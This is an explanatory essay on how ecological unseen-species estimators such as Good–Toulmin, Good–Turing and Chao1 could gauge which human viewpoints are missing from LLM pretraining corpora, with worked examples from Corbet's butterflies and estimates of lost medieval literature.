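# Estimating which human viewpoints are missing from pretraining data

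## What does it mean for a viewpoint to be missing from training data?

A large language model learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word in existing text. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, which is so large that most of its text has to come from the web. They then use far less material to turn the model into an assistant, so the pretraining corpus determines much of what the model can learn about human opinion. Every corpus has gaps, because some communities pass on their views by word of mouth, some languages hardly appear on the web, and developers discard most of the pages they collect.

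Here, a viewpoint is any perspective that a text can express on a question. A viewpoint on what is good, right or important is a value position. Showing that a corpus lacks some viewpoints is fairly easy, but saying how many is much harder, because nobody can list what is missing from a corpus just by reading it. Ecologists and literary historians have statistical methods for estimating what a sample has missed. Whether these methods would work on a pretraining corpus depends partly on how developers make it.

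### How developers build a corpus

Most openly documented corpora begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026), Common Crawl has saved snapshots of a sizable part of the web since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes. About 60% of the data behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from it, though the largest developers seem to have since moved to their own crawlers. A single crawl, announced in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026), has 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) and includes 767.9 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

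Few developers explain how they get from an archive like this to a training set. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives much more detail, and the models' web text makes a good worked example.

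The team started with 104 Common Crawl releases, running to the end of 2024. Software first stripped the code from each page and kept the readable words. A series of filters then removed spam and adult sites, along with documents that were very short, very long, full of symbols, or repetitive. As part of this filtering, a small classifier guessed the language of each document, and the team kept only those with English text. The team then deduplicated the documents, removing identical or nearly identical texts in three passes.

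| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering, including the English-only rule | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The drop overstates how much content was lost. A page that Common Crawl saved in thirty months counts thirty times in the top row, and deleting twenty-nine of those copies loses no content. Removing exact copies alone cut *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus drawn from twelve years of the same archive, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The table cannot show how much distinct material was removed along with the copies.

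Developers then score the remaining text for quality. The Olmo 3 team trained a classifier to distinguish instruction, explanation and chat data from a sample of ordinary web pages and ran it over the whole collection, so "quality" here means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. The last step is mixing, where developers decide how much of each kind of text to train on. The team had sorted its web text into 24 topics. To set each topic's share, it trained many tiny models on different blends, tested each one on a set of benchmark tasks, and fitted formulas that predict test performance from the blend. The chosen blend gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, higher-scoring text also got more weight. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

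The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs supply 13.6%, and most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

Other corpora are larger. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that recent models with downloadable weights were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The Marin project, whose pipeline the paper describes, started with 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 datasets that other groups had already prepared. Such reuse is common, so a page that one group discarded years ago may be missing from several later corpora whose makers never considered it.

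### Where a viewpoint drops out

A viewpoint can fail to reach the model at five points: people never wrote it down, they wrote it down but not online, it was online but the crawler did not fetch it, the crawler fetched it but a filter removed it, or it stayed in the corpus but other text far outweighed it.

A viewpoint can be missing from training data because nobody wrote it down. Dennison (2025), in *What AI doesn't know*, warns that the world is losing local and traditional wisdom as generative AI becomes the main way to find information. CleanTechnica (2025), in its account of Dennison's argument, notes that oral histories are among the things models leave out. Slashdot's *Generative AI Systems Miss Vast Bodies of Human Knowledge, Study Finds* reports that researchers recorded 12,495 medicinal uses of plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, and that more than 75%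 of them were unique to a single local language. These are facts about plants rather than values, but a moral view that only one small community holds can be missing for the same reason, since a web crawl will not find it if the community's speakers do not write.

A viewpoint can be written down but not online, since a good deal of writing sits in archives, local newspapers and small print runs that nobody has digitised. Sometimes the owners of a record also want to keep control of it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities who gave them. Gaps of this sort are arguably not always defects for developers to repair.

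A viewpoint can be online and still be missing from training data because the pages that express it were never crawled. Common Crawl fetches two to three billion addresses a month, which is only part of the web, and it favours sites that are well connected by links. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) estimate that about 40% of the web domains within its reach form a stable core, while the rest appear in only some crawls. They point out that if the crawler never fetches a page, "no downstream filter can recover it". However, the highest-ranking domains also tend to be underrepresented by page count, because Common Crawl limits the load it puts on any one server and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers to stay away.

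How often websites make those requests varies with their political leaning. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites block Common Crawl's crawler. They also checked 3,668 news outlets for rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. Of the outlets that a media-rating site classed as politically neutral, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. This skews which sources can be collected, but it is less clear how much it skews viewpoints, since other sites quote and repeat what outlets that block crawlers publish.

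Some viewpoints are crawled but then filtered out. Language filters are the least selective. The Olmo 3 team kept English, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports keeping web pages in English and Chinese for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. An argument that people have made online only in Tamil would be lost from either corpus, however many of them have made it. Quality filters are more selective, but they can remove a sermon or an angry forum post that states a position clearly because it looks nothing like a helpful answer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier work in which filters disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

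A viewpoint can be kept in the training data but swamped by everything else. If a thousand documents in the Olmo 3 mix express some viewpoint, they make up about one document in four million. Mixing can make that share even smaller, because the team chose its topic weights to improve scores on tests that lean towards science, mathematics and code, which gave it no reason to add weight to topics that don't improve those scores. The team also passed over small sources at this stage, reasoning that valuable but small data "may not be impactful in pretraining" and belongs in a later, shorter phase of training.

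### Absent, rare and unexpressed

Counting viewpoints requires distinguishing types from items. A type is a kind of thing, and an item is a single sighting of it. A birdwatcher who sees forty sparrows and one kingfisher has forty-one items and two types. In a corpus, the types are viewpoints and the items are statements of them, so a hundred posts arguing that eating meat is wrong are a hundred items of roughly one type. Deduplication changes the number of items but doesn't necessarily change the number of types.

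When people say that a viewpoint is "missing" from a language model, they may mean any of three things. Imagine a fishing community that believes nobody should sell the first catch of the season. This view is absent if it appears in no document in the training corpus, and very rare if it appears in three documents among billions. It is present but unexpressed if it appears in thousands of documents but never in the model's answers to questions about the ethics of selling fish.

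An unexpressed viewpoint is easy to mistake for an absent one, because most people can question a model but few can search its corpus. There is some reason to expect unexpressed viewpoints to be common. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, holds that models trained on vast and diverse data still produce output towards the "center" of the distribution. The paper builds a theoretical model of what happens when a community relies on such output, but it does not measure how many viewpoints a real language model leaves unsaid. The distinction also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Only new text can supply an absent viewpoint. For a rare one, developers could repeat or add to the few documents they have, and for an unexpressed one, a different question or a change in later training might be enough.

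Missing viewpoints matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, because a model cannot learn to represent a position, or weigh it against others, from text it wasn't trained on. It may be able to approximate the position from similar ones, but it will have little information about who holds it, why they hold it, and what would violate it. Later training may not fill the gap, because developers often design it to elicit what the model learned in pretraining. The Olmo 3 team, for example, wanted a base model whose capabilities in reasoning, tool use and instruction following could "be easily elicited during post-training". Extending this to values is an inference, but a fairly natural one, because when developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, the raters can only reward positions that appear in those answers.

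### Two kinds of zero

A count of zero can arise in two ways. UCLA OARC's statistics tutorial *zero inflated poisson regression* gives the example of wildlife biologists who ask visitors to a state park how many fish they caught. A visitor who fished but by chance caught nothing is a sampling zero. A visitor who never fished is a structural zero, and would have caught nothing however long they stayed. The biologists have no data on who fished, so they record both visitors as 0.

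A viewpoint missing from a corpus is a sampling zero if it could have appeared but by chance did not, for example because the crawler happened to skip the small blog that published it. It is a structural zero if it could not have appeared however large the corpus grew. Views that nobody has written down are structural zeros, as are views published only on sites that always block the crawler. Whether an absence is structural depends on how the corpus is collected. An argument that exists only in Tamil is a structural zero for an English-only corpus, but if the developers drop the language rule, the argument could get in, and its absence might then be a sampling zero.

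More sampling of the same kind will gradually turn up the sampling zeros, and a statistician may be able to estimate their number from the existing sample. But the sample may give no hint of the structural zeros, so finding them takes outside knowledge, such as a survey of what people believe or a catalogue of languages.

Paris and colleagues compare repeated crawls of the web to the repeated counts ecologists make of animal populations, where the total includes animals that were never caught. If we apply this comparison to viewpoints, the corpus is the survey, each statement is an animal, and each viewpoint is a species. The task is to estimate from the recorded species how many others the survey missed.

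## How can a sample show what it does not contain?

The methods for doing this go back to a box of butterflies. In the early 1940s the British naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping in Malaya, and came home with a table of how many species he had caught once, how many he had caught twice, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from two more years of trapping. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give his counts for species caught up to fifteen times:

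| Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Fisher had to estimate the number of species Corbet never caught. The counts for the species he did catch give some idea of that number. If he had caught each of them dozens of times, he would be unlikely to have missed any others. But he caught 118 species only once, and others just as rare could easily have stayed out of his traps, so he probably missed some.

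### The Good–Toulmin sum

Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, answered by fitting a curve. In their curve, the number of species caught k times is proportional to x^k/k, where x is a constant slightly below 1. It fitted Corbet's catch well, although it predicted 135 singletons (species caught once) and he had 118. In 1956 I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula that needs no curve. For a second trip as long as the first, it adds the species caught an odd number of times and subtracts those caught an even number of times:

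Odd: 118 + 44 + 29 + 20 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 6 = 255

Even: 74 + 24 + 22 + 19 + 15 + 14 + 12 = 180

New species: 255 − 180 = 75

So Corbet could expect about 75 new species. The 1943 paper gives counts for species with up to 24 specimens, and extending the sum to include all of them also gives 75, though the running total moves between 66 and 80 along the way.

To see why alternately adding and subtracting these counts can predict the number of new species, suppose Corbet catches a species at random moments, at an average rate of λ specimens per two years. The chance that he catches none on the first trip is e^(−λ). The chance that he catches at least one on a second trip t times as long is 1 − e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the species is new on the second trip, and summing these products over all species gives the expected number of new ones.

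The trick is to expand 1 − e^(−tλ) as the series tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − … and multiply each term by e^(−λ). The kth term then becomes t^k times e^(−λ)λ^k/k!, which is exactly the chance of catching the species k times on the first trip. Adding up those chances over all species gives the expected number of species caught k times. If E(f1) stands for the expected number of singletons, E(f2) for the expected number of doubletons (species caught twice), and so on, then:

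expected new species = t × E(f1) − t² × E(f2) + t³ × E(f3) − …

The formula no longer contains the unknown rates. Substituting Corbet's actual counts for the expected ones and setting t = 1 gives the sum above.

Until recently, nobody had a well-founded way to estimate how far off such a prediction might be. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives one for second trips no longer than the first. When the trips are equally long, the variance of the error is roughly the number of species already caught plus the predicted number of new ones. Corbet had caught 620 species, including the 119 that he caught more than 24 times, so the variance is about 620 + 75 = 695 and the standard deviation about 26. A 95% interval for the number of new species therefore runs from about 23 to about 127, which is precise enough to help decide whether a second trip is worthwhile, but not for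 much more.

### The chance that the next item is new

Suppose Corbet goes back and catches one more butterfly. Then t = 1/n, where n is the number of butterflies he already has, so every term after the first is negligible and the formula reduces to f1/n. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen type. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited Alan Turing. According to *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017), the two had worked on it during the war because they needed the frequencies of rare elements in German ciphers, including elements they had not yet seen.

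We can see why the formula works without using calculus. If we shuffle the n items into a random order, the last item's type is new only if the item is a singleton, meaning that no other item shares its type. Since f1 of the n items are singletons, the chance of this is f1/n.

Strictly, this argument gives the missing mass of a sample with n − 1 items, because the last item was the test. The difference hardly matters, because the resulting bias is at most 2/(n + 1), according to a proof cited by Lee and Böhme (2024) in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regardless of how many types there are or how unevenly the items are spread among them. Lee and Böhme also wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. The formulas it found had about 80% of the mean squared error of Good–Turing, a modest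 improvement.

For the butterflies, R Documentation's *corbet* lists 9,031 specimens, so the missing mass is 118/9,031, or about 1.3%. That is probably a little high. Fisher and colleagues mention that once Corbet had 24 specimens of a species, he no longer collected every one he saw, so the denominator would have been larger had he kept going.

### From a share to a number

Corbet can't work out how many unseen species there are just from knowing that they make up 1.3% of the butterflies. There could be ten that he was unlucky to miss or ten thousand that hardly anyone will ever see. He also needs to know how rare an unseen species typically is.

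The singletons give a limit on this. By the same shuffling argument, the last item belongs to a type that had appeared exactly once before only if that type is now a doubleton. There are 2 × f2 such items, so the singletons' combined share of the population is about 2 × f2/n, and the average share of each is about 2 × f2/(n × f1). Types that the sample missed should on average be no more common than types it caught once. Dividing the missing mass by the singletons' average share therefore gives a number that the unseen types should at least equal. With the small correction for n − 1, it comes to:

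unseen types ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × f1²/(2 × f2)

Adding the number of types already seen gives the Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. Scholars of medieval literature later used it with literary works as the types and manuscripts as the items.

Chao's own proof doesn't need to assume that unseen types are rarer. Let p be the share of the population that belongs to a given type, and let Σ mean a sum over all types, seen and unseen. In a random sample of n items, the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are:

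E(f0) = Σ (1 − p)ⁿ

E(f1) = n × Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

E(f2) = (n(n − 1)/2) × Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is a general fact about two lists of numbers: if you multiply them together item by item, add up the products and square the total, the result can't exceed the sum of squares of one list times the sum of squares of the other. Here, one list has the square root of (1 − p)ⁿ for each type, and the other has the square root of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². The product of the two entries for a type is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so:

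[Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]² ≤ [Σ (1 − p)ⁿ] × [Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²]

The three sums are the ones in the expected counts. Substituting gives (E(f1)/n)² ≤ E(f0) × 2E(f2)/(n(n − 1)), which rearranges to:

E(f0) ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E(f1)²/(2 × E(f2))

Here Chao1 becomes a lower bound, but the bound applies to expected counts. In practice people use the counts they observed, so a particular estimate can exceed the true number by chance.

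The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common, which is almost never true. But Chao and Colwell point out that Chao1 is nearly exact as long as the rare types are about equally rare, however much the common ones differ. This is because a common type has practically no chance of appearing zero, one or two times, so it adds almost nothing to any of the three sums. For Corbet's data, Chao1 gives 118²/(2 × 74) ≈ 94 unseen species, and so at least 714 in all. Corbet's neglect of common species doesn't affect this estimate, since the formula uses only f1 and f2.

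If the rare types differ a lot in frequency, Chao1 can greatly underestimate the number of unseen types. Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, calculates the shortfall when types' frequencies follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape parameter α. The expected number of unseen types is then (1 + 1/α) times the Chao1 bound. The bound is therefore only half the expected number when α = 1, which corresponds to the standard broken-stick model in ecology, and a third when α = 0.5.

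A sample alone cannot give an upper bound on richness, the total number of types. If Malaya had another million butterfly species, each making up one butterfly in a trillion, together they would be a millionth of all butterflies, and Corbet's catch of about nine thousand would almost certainly include none of them. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) calls the estimation of richness "an ill-posed problem" for this reason. Theorists avoid the problem by assuming that every type makes up at least some known share, 1/k, of the population. Under that assumption, the paper shows that Chao1 improves on a plain count of seen types when the sample size, n, is at least about as large as k. When n is much smaller than k, Chao1's worst-case error is hardly better than that of the plain count.

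### Nearly complete coverage, far from complete richness

In an invented example with viewpoints in place of butterflies, someone collects 10,000 statements on one moral question and sorts them into 60 positions. Twelve positions appear once and four appear twice.

The missing mass is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, so coverage is 99.88%, which is excellent by most standards. Someone who kept reading would find a new position about once every 830 statements.

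Chao1, however, estimates 0.9999 × 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 unseen positions. By this estimate, the question has at least 78 positions, and the sample contains at most 77% of them. The two figures are consistent because the unseen positions are rare. A position that appears once in this sample has an estimated true frequency of about one statement in 15,000 (lower than the naive one in 10,000, since a position that rare could easily have been missed). Eighteen positions at that frequency add up to 0.12% of statements.

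Coverage counts every statement equally, so a position held by half the population matters thousands of times more than one held by a few people, whereas richness counts every position equally. Coverage suits a developer who wants to predict the next statement, but it is close to useless for detecting views that are missing altogether, because it can be nearly perfect while a quarter of the positions are absent.

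Collecting more statements reveals new positions slowly. Under Chao and Colwell's formulas for extra sampling, finding nine of the eighteen positions would take about 10,400 more statements, slightly more than doubling the sample. Finding all eighteen would take about 81,000.

The figure of eighteen is uncertain because it depends on two small counts. If one singleton had turned up a second time, there would be eleven singletons and five doubletons, and the bound would drop to 12. If one doubleton had turned up only once, the bound would rise to 28. The usual 95% interval, which Chao and Colwell also give, runs from about 5 unseen positions to about 71. Moving one statement from one pile to another can therefore change the bound more than collecting thousands of new ones, so the person sorting the statements has considerable influence over the result.

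### Other estimators

Several other estimators also work from the rare types. Gotelli and Colwell, in *Estimating species richness*, set out the ones that ecologists use most.

The jackknife relies on the fact that a smaller sample contains fewer types. It leaves out part of the data, measures how far the count of types falls, and raises the full count accordingly. The first-order version adds f1 to the number of types seen, and the second-order version adds 2 × f1 − f2. The first-order estimate can never be more than double the number of types seen, even if the sample is tiny.

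ACE, the abundance-based coverage estimator, uses more of the table. It treats types with more than ten items as complete and estimates coverage among those with ten or fewer. It then divides the number of these rarer types by that coverage and adds a term that grows with how unevenly common they are. Chiu's estimator takes into account the number of types seen three times, which helps show how much the rare types differ, and raises Chao1's estimate of unseen types by up to half.

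Applied to Corbet's butterflies, the formulas give:

| Estimator | Counts it uses | Unseen species | Total species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1 to 10 specimens | 92 | 712 |
| Chao1 | 1 and 2 | 94 | 714 |
| First-order jackknife | 1 | 118 | 738 |
| Chiu's estimator | 1, 2 and 3 | 122 | 742 |
| Second-order jackknife | 1 and 2 | 162 | 782 |

The estimates of how many species Corbet missed differ by a factor of almost two. The totals look close together because each consists mostly of species he had already caught. Gotelli and Colwell advise treating all of these estimates as lower bounds, because most estimators come out too low in tests against known populations. Many also rise as the sample grows, which means that the sample was too small to give a stable estimate.

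How well a sample can be used to estimate what is missing depends on the place. In one plot of Costa Rican rainforest, ecologists grew 952 seedlings from 121 soil samples and found 34 tree species. The estimated total levelled off after about 30 samples, and with all 121, an estimated one or two species were still missing. At La Selva, also in Costa Rica, entomologists have been collecting ants for nearly thirty years and still add one or two species to the list every year.

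Richness gives a position with one supporter the same weight as a position with a million, so a measure between richness and coverage, such as a Hill number, is sometimes more useful. The Hill number of order q is (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a larger q gives more weight to common types. At q = 0 it equals richness. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next item is. At q = 2 it is one divided by the chance that two random items belong to the same type. Each can be read as an "effective" number of types, meaning how many equally common types would be just as diverse.

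Suppose that five positions in the invented example account for 1,900 statements each and the other 55 share the remaining 500. The Hill numbers would be 60 at q = 0, about 6.8 at q = 1 and about 5.5 at q = 2. Eighteen more positions, with 0.12% of statements between them, would hardly change the last two figures. This makes Hill numbers of order 1 and 2 much easier to estimate than richness, but also poor at detecting missing minorities.

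### How far ahead a sample can predict

Richness is the total that an endless second expedition would find. A more modest aim is to predict what a longer but finite one would find. In practice, the Good–Toulmin formula breaks down at this once t exceeds 1, meaning the second trip is longer than the first, though the formula seems to apply to any t.

The problem is the factor t^k. If Corbet's return trip lasted four years, t would be 2, and the successive terms would be 2 × 118, −4 × 74, 8 × 44 and so on, with each count multiplied by twice as much as the last. After fourteen terms the total is −188,220 new species. After fifteen it is 8,388, and after all 24 it is about −29 million. The formula is still correct on average over many trips, but Corbet made only one, and random variation in how many species he caught fourteen or fifteen times outweighs everything else.

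Cutting the sum off after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve this, because the last term kept can dominate and drag the estimate up or down. Orlitsky and colleagues choose the cut-off at random and average over all the possible choices, so that the overshoots and undershoots largely cancel. In effect, this multiplies each term by a weight that falls towards zero for the more common species. An estimator that Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted proposed in 1976, in a paper on how many words Shakespeare knew, is a special case. For Corbet's four-year return trip, the weights that Orlitsky and colleagues found to work best leave only the first four or five terms and predict 104 or 121 new species. Both predictions are at least believable, though the gap between them comes only from a choice about rounding.

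Orlitsky and colleagues then prove that smoothed estimators can predict for values of t up to some multiple of the logarithm of n, and that no estimator can do better for every possible population. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, and that of a billion is about 21, so a sample 100,000 times larger allows prediction only a little more than twice as far ahead, relative to its own size.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when there are few types, because it expresses the error as a percentage of the number of new items, which is the largest possible number of new types. In the invented example, a 1% error over another 10,000 statements would be 100 positions, while the first 10,000 statements contained only 60.

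Good–Turing estimates the total share of the unseen types, whereas the method in *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2017) estimates how many unseen types there are at each level of rarity. The paper shows that this works about as well as counting directly in a sample larger by a logarithmic factor. The method can show that a population probably has many types with a frequency of around one in 20,000, but, like Good–Turing, it can't identify the unseen ones.

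Eriksson proves that, for t up to 1, the Good–Toulmin formula has a worst-case squared error at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve, so there is little point in looking for a replacement. For somewhat larger t, Eriksson constructs a new estimator by searching for the weights that give the smallest worst-case error. In a simulation with US surnames, using a sample of about 1,000 and t = 5, the new estimator's nominal 95% prediction intervals contained the true answer 94.9% of the time, while intervals built around the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator almost never did. The new intervals' coverage was lower, at 78%, when all the types were equally common.

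Beyond the logarithmic limit, prediction needs an assumption about the rare types. The usual one is a power law, in which the number of types with frequencies above x grows like x^(−α) as x gets smaller. Eriksson shows that a simple estimate of α, the number of singletons divided by the number of types seen, works well under this assumption. If S is the number of types seen, the predicted number of new types is:

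S × ((1 + t)^(f1/S) − 1)

In the invented example, f1/S is 12/60, or 0.2. A second collection a hundred times the size of the first should then contain about 91 new positions, whereas Chao1 gave a minimum of 18. The two figures are compatible because 18 is a lower bound and 91 is a forecast. But the forecast grows without limit as t grows, so most of the difference comes from the assumed power law, not from the statements. When Eriksson compared methods on real data, including *Hamlet* and a set of butterfly records, neither the power-law methods nor the others were consistently better.

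### When items come in groups

So far we have considered items observed one at a time, but real observations often come in batches, such as a day's catch of butterflies or a document that states several positions. Ecologists then often use incidence data, which record the species present in each trap, plot or day but not the number of individuals. Chao and Colwell recommend this for herd animals, whose individuals are hard to count, and for moving animals that an observer could easily count twice.

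Chao2 is the incidence version of Chao1. It uses the same formula but replaces singletons with species found in only one sampling unit, doubletons with species found in exactly two, and n with the number of units. It requires the units, rather than individual animals, to be chosen randomly and independently.

Earlier theory for incidence data usually assumed that species occur in a unit independently of one another. Eriksson drops this assumption, which seems right for documents and similar units, since people who hold one view often hold certain others. The paper requires only that no unit contain more than some fixed number of types. Without such a limit, prediction would be hopeless. For example, if all the animals on an island lived in a single cave, an expedition would find either every species or none.

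With the limit, the Good–Toulmin formula still works, and its error shrinks with sample size at the same rate as before, but its worst-case squared error grows with the square of the largest number of types in a unit. Eriksson's estimator for larger t and the power-law method also still work. The prediction intervals do not, and it is still an open problem how to build them when types cluster strongly. As a rule of thumb, Eriksson suggests that clustering is negligible if the number of pairs of types that first appeared together is small compared with the number of types found.

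### What the estimators assume

The estimators need no model of how common each type is, but they do need several other things to be true, at least roughly:

- Items, or sampling units for incidence data, enter the sample at random and independently of one another.
- The population stays the same during sampling, so types don't appear, die out or change their shares.
- Taking an item doesn't noticeably change what is left to sample.
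- The observer can tell one item from another and assign each to the right type.
- Every type that the estimate is meant to include has some chance of entering the sample.
- For Chao1 to be close to the true number and not just a lower bound, the rare types must be about equally rare.

Web text breaks some of these assumptions, and the violations can be hard to notice. One of Eriksson's test sets consisted of messages on a social network. The accuracy of the predictions looked entirely different when the messages were shuffled than when they were in the order people had sent them, which suggests that the population of senders was changing over time. Eriksson proposes a check that anyone can run, which is to use the early part of the data to predict what the later part will contain and see whether the prediction comes true. This can reveal a changing population but not a structural zero, because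 a type that could never enter the sample is missing from both parts.

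## How much medieval literature was lost, according to unseen species estimators?

Literary historians know which medieval stories survive and want to estimate how many were lost, much as Corbet wanted to estimate how many butterfly species he had missed. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) applied the Chao1 estimator to tales of knights and heroes in six languages. It estimates that at most about 68% of the tales survive, along with about 9% of the manuscripts that contained them.

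### Works as species, manuscripts as sightings

A work is a story, such as *Beowulf*, and a document is a handwritten copy of it. In the study, each work counts as a species and each surviving document as a sighting. Fires, insects and bookbinders who cut up old parchment destroyed most copies, and the remaining copies are the sample. A work is lost only when its last copy is, so a much larger share of works than of documents can survive.

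The team counted heroic and chivalric fiction in Dutch, English, French, German, Icelandic and Irish, and found 799 works in 3,648 documents. A manuscript that contains several works counts as one document for each work. Fragments count too, even a strip of parchment from the spine of a later book, but scattered pieces of one manuscript count as a single document.

In Dutch, 75 works survive in 167 documents. Of these works, 45 survive in one document, 13 in two, and the most widely preserved in 17. Chao1 then gives:

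missing works ≥ (166/167) × 45²/(2 × 13) ≈ 77.4

share surviving ≤ 75/(75 + 77.4) ≈ 49.2%

If someone found a second copy of one of the 45 singletons tomorrow, the estimate would rise to about 52%. The results for all six languages, with ranges that the team obtained by repeatedly resampling the data, are:

| Language | Works | Documents | f1 | f2 | Works surviving | Documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
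| English | 69 | 176 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% (22.9–57.0) | 4.9% (2.4–8.7) |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% (33.9–66.6) | 7.5% (4.0–14.0) |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% (43.1–64.2) | 5.4% (3.8–7.4) |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% (63.2–90.5) | 16.9% (10.2–28.6) |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% (64.8–91.8) | 14.5% (8.6–25.5) |
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% (70.3–91.1) | 19.2% (11.9–31.0) |
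| All six | 799 | 3,648 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% (63.2–73.5) | 9.0% (7.5–10.7) |

The ranges are too wide to rank English, Dutch and French against each other, but the gap between English and Irish is clear.

Because Chao1 gives a lower bound on the number of missing works, these percentages are upper bounds on survival. (The paper's one description of them as an upper bound on the loss is evidently a mistake, since even more may have disappeared, according to the same sentence.) The ranges account only for chance in which copies survived, not for Chao1's tendency to underestimate the number of missing works, so true survival could be below the whole range.

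The team pooled the counts for all six languages as if they came from one literature, which gives about 1,170 original works, 372 of them missing. Adding up the six separate estimates gives a tighter bound, with about 492 works missing and no more than 62% surviving. The pooled bound is looser because it mixes literatures whose rare works had quite different chances of surviving.

### From missing works to missing documents

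The team estimated the number of missing documents using minimum additional sampling, a method that Chao, Colwell and two colleagues published in 2009. Ecologists can use it to estimate how many more animals they must observe to see every species at least once.

Suppose scholars go on to find x times as many documents as they already have. By the reasoning behind Chao1, a work now known from one document should turn up 2 × f2 × x/f1 more times on average, so its chance of remaining a singleton is e^(−2 × f2 × x/f1). Meanwhile, some unseen works will turn up once and become new singletons. Together, the two groups should number f1 × (1 + x) × e^(−2 × f2 × x/f1). When no singletons remain, Chao1 predicts no more unseen works, so the method looks for the x at which this expected number drops to one half:

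2 × f1 × (1 + x) = e^(2 × f2 × x/f1)

For Dutch, x is about 12.26, which means about 2,048 documents beyond the 167 already known. That makes 2,215 in total, of which 7.5% survive. Kestemont and Karsdorp's earlier study of the Dutch material alone, *Estimating the Loss of Medieval Literature with an Unseen Species Model*, reported 8.15% because it divided the known documents by the additional documents only, not by the total. For all six languages together, the original total is about 40,614.

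Using this number as the size of the original population is a rule of thumb. By the same formula, Corbet would have needed about 53,000 more butterflies to see every species, and Malaya surely had far more butterflies than that. Kestemont and Karsdorp argue that the rule is reasonable for manuscripts because most missing works probably existed in very few copies, so anyone who had found all the works would also have found most of the documents. They still expect the estimate to be too low.

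### An earlier estimator for printed books

Historians of printing had already derived a similar formula in a different way. Egghe and Proot (2007), in *The estimation of the number of lost multi-copy documents*, studied the printed programmes for plays that pupils staged at Jesuit schools in and around Flanders before 1773. Of the 804 editions in their data, 714 survived in one copy and 82 in two.

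Their model assumes that printers made the same number of copies, a, of every edition, and that every copy had the same chance, p, of disappearing. The chance that a whole edition disappeared is then p^a. The ratio of doubletons to singletons determines p, which leads to:

share of editions missing = (1 + 2 × f2/((a − 1) × f1))^(−a)

Nobody knows the print run, a, for most editions, but it barely affects the estimate when runs are large. The formula estimates that 79.4% of editions are missing if runs were 150 copies, and 79.5% if they were 750. The 804 known editions are therefore about a fifth of an estimated 3,903. Chao1 estimates 3,105 missing editions from the same counts, close to Egghe and Proot's 3,099.

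To test the formula, Egghe and Proot simulated collections of 1,000 to 10,000 editions and drew 1,000 copies at random from each, thirty times. The average estimates were within about 2% of the true values, although single estimates varied a good deal more.

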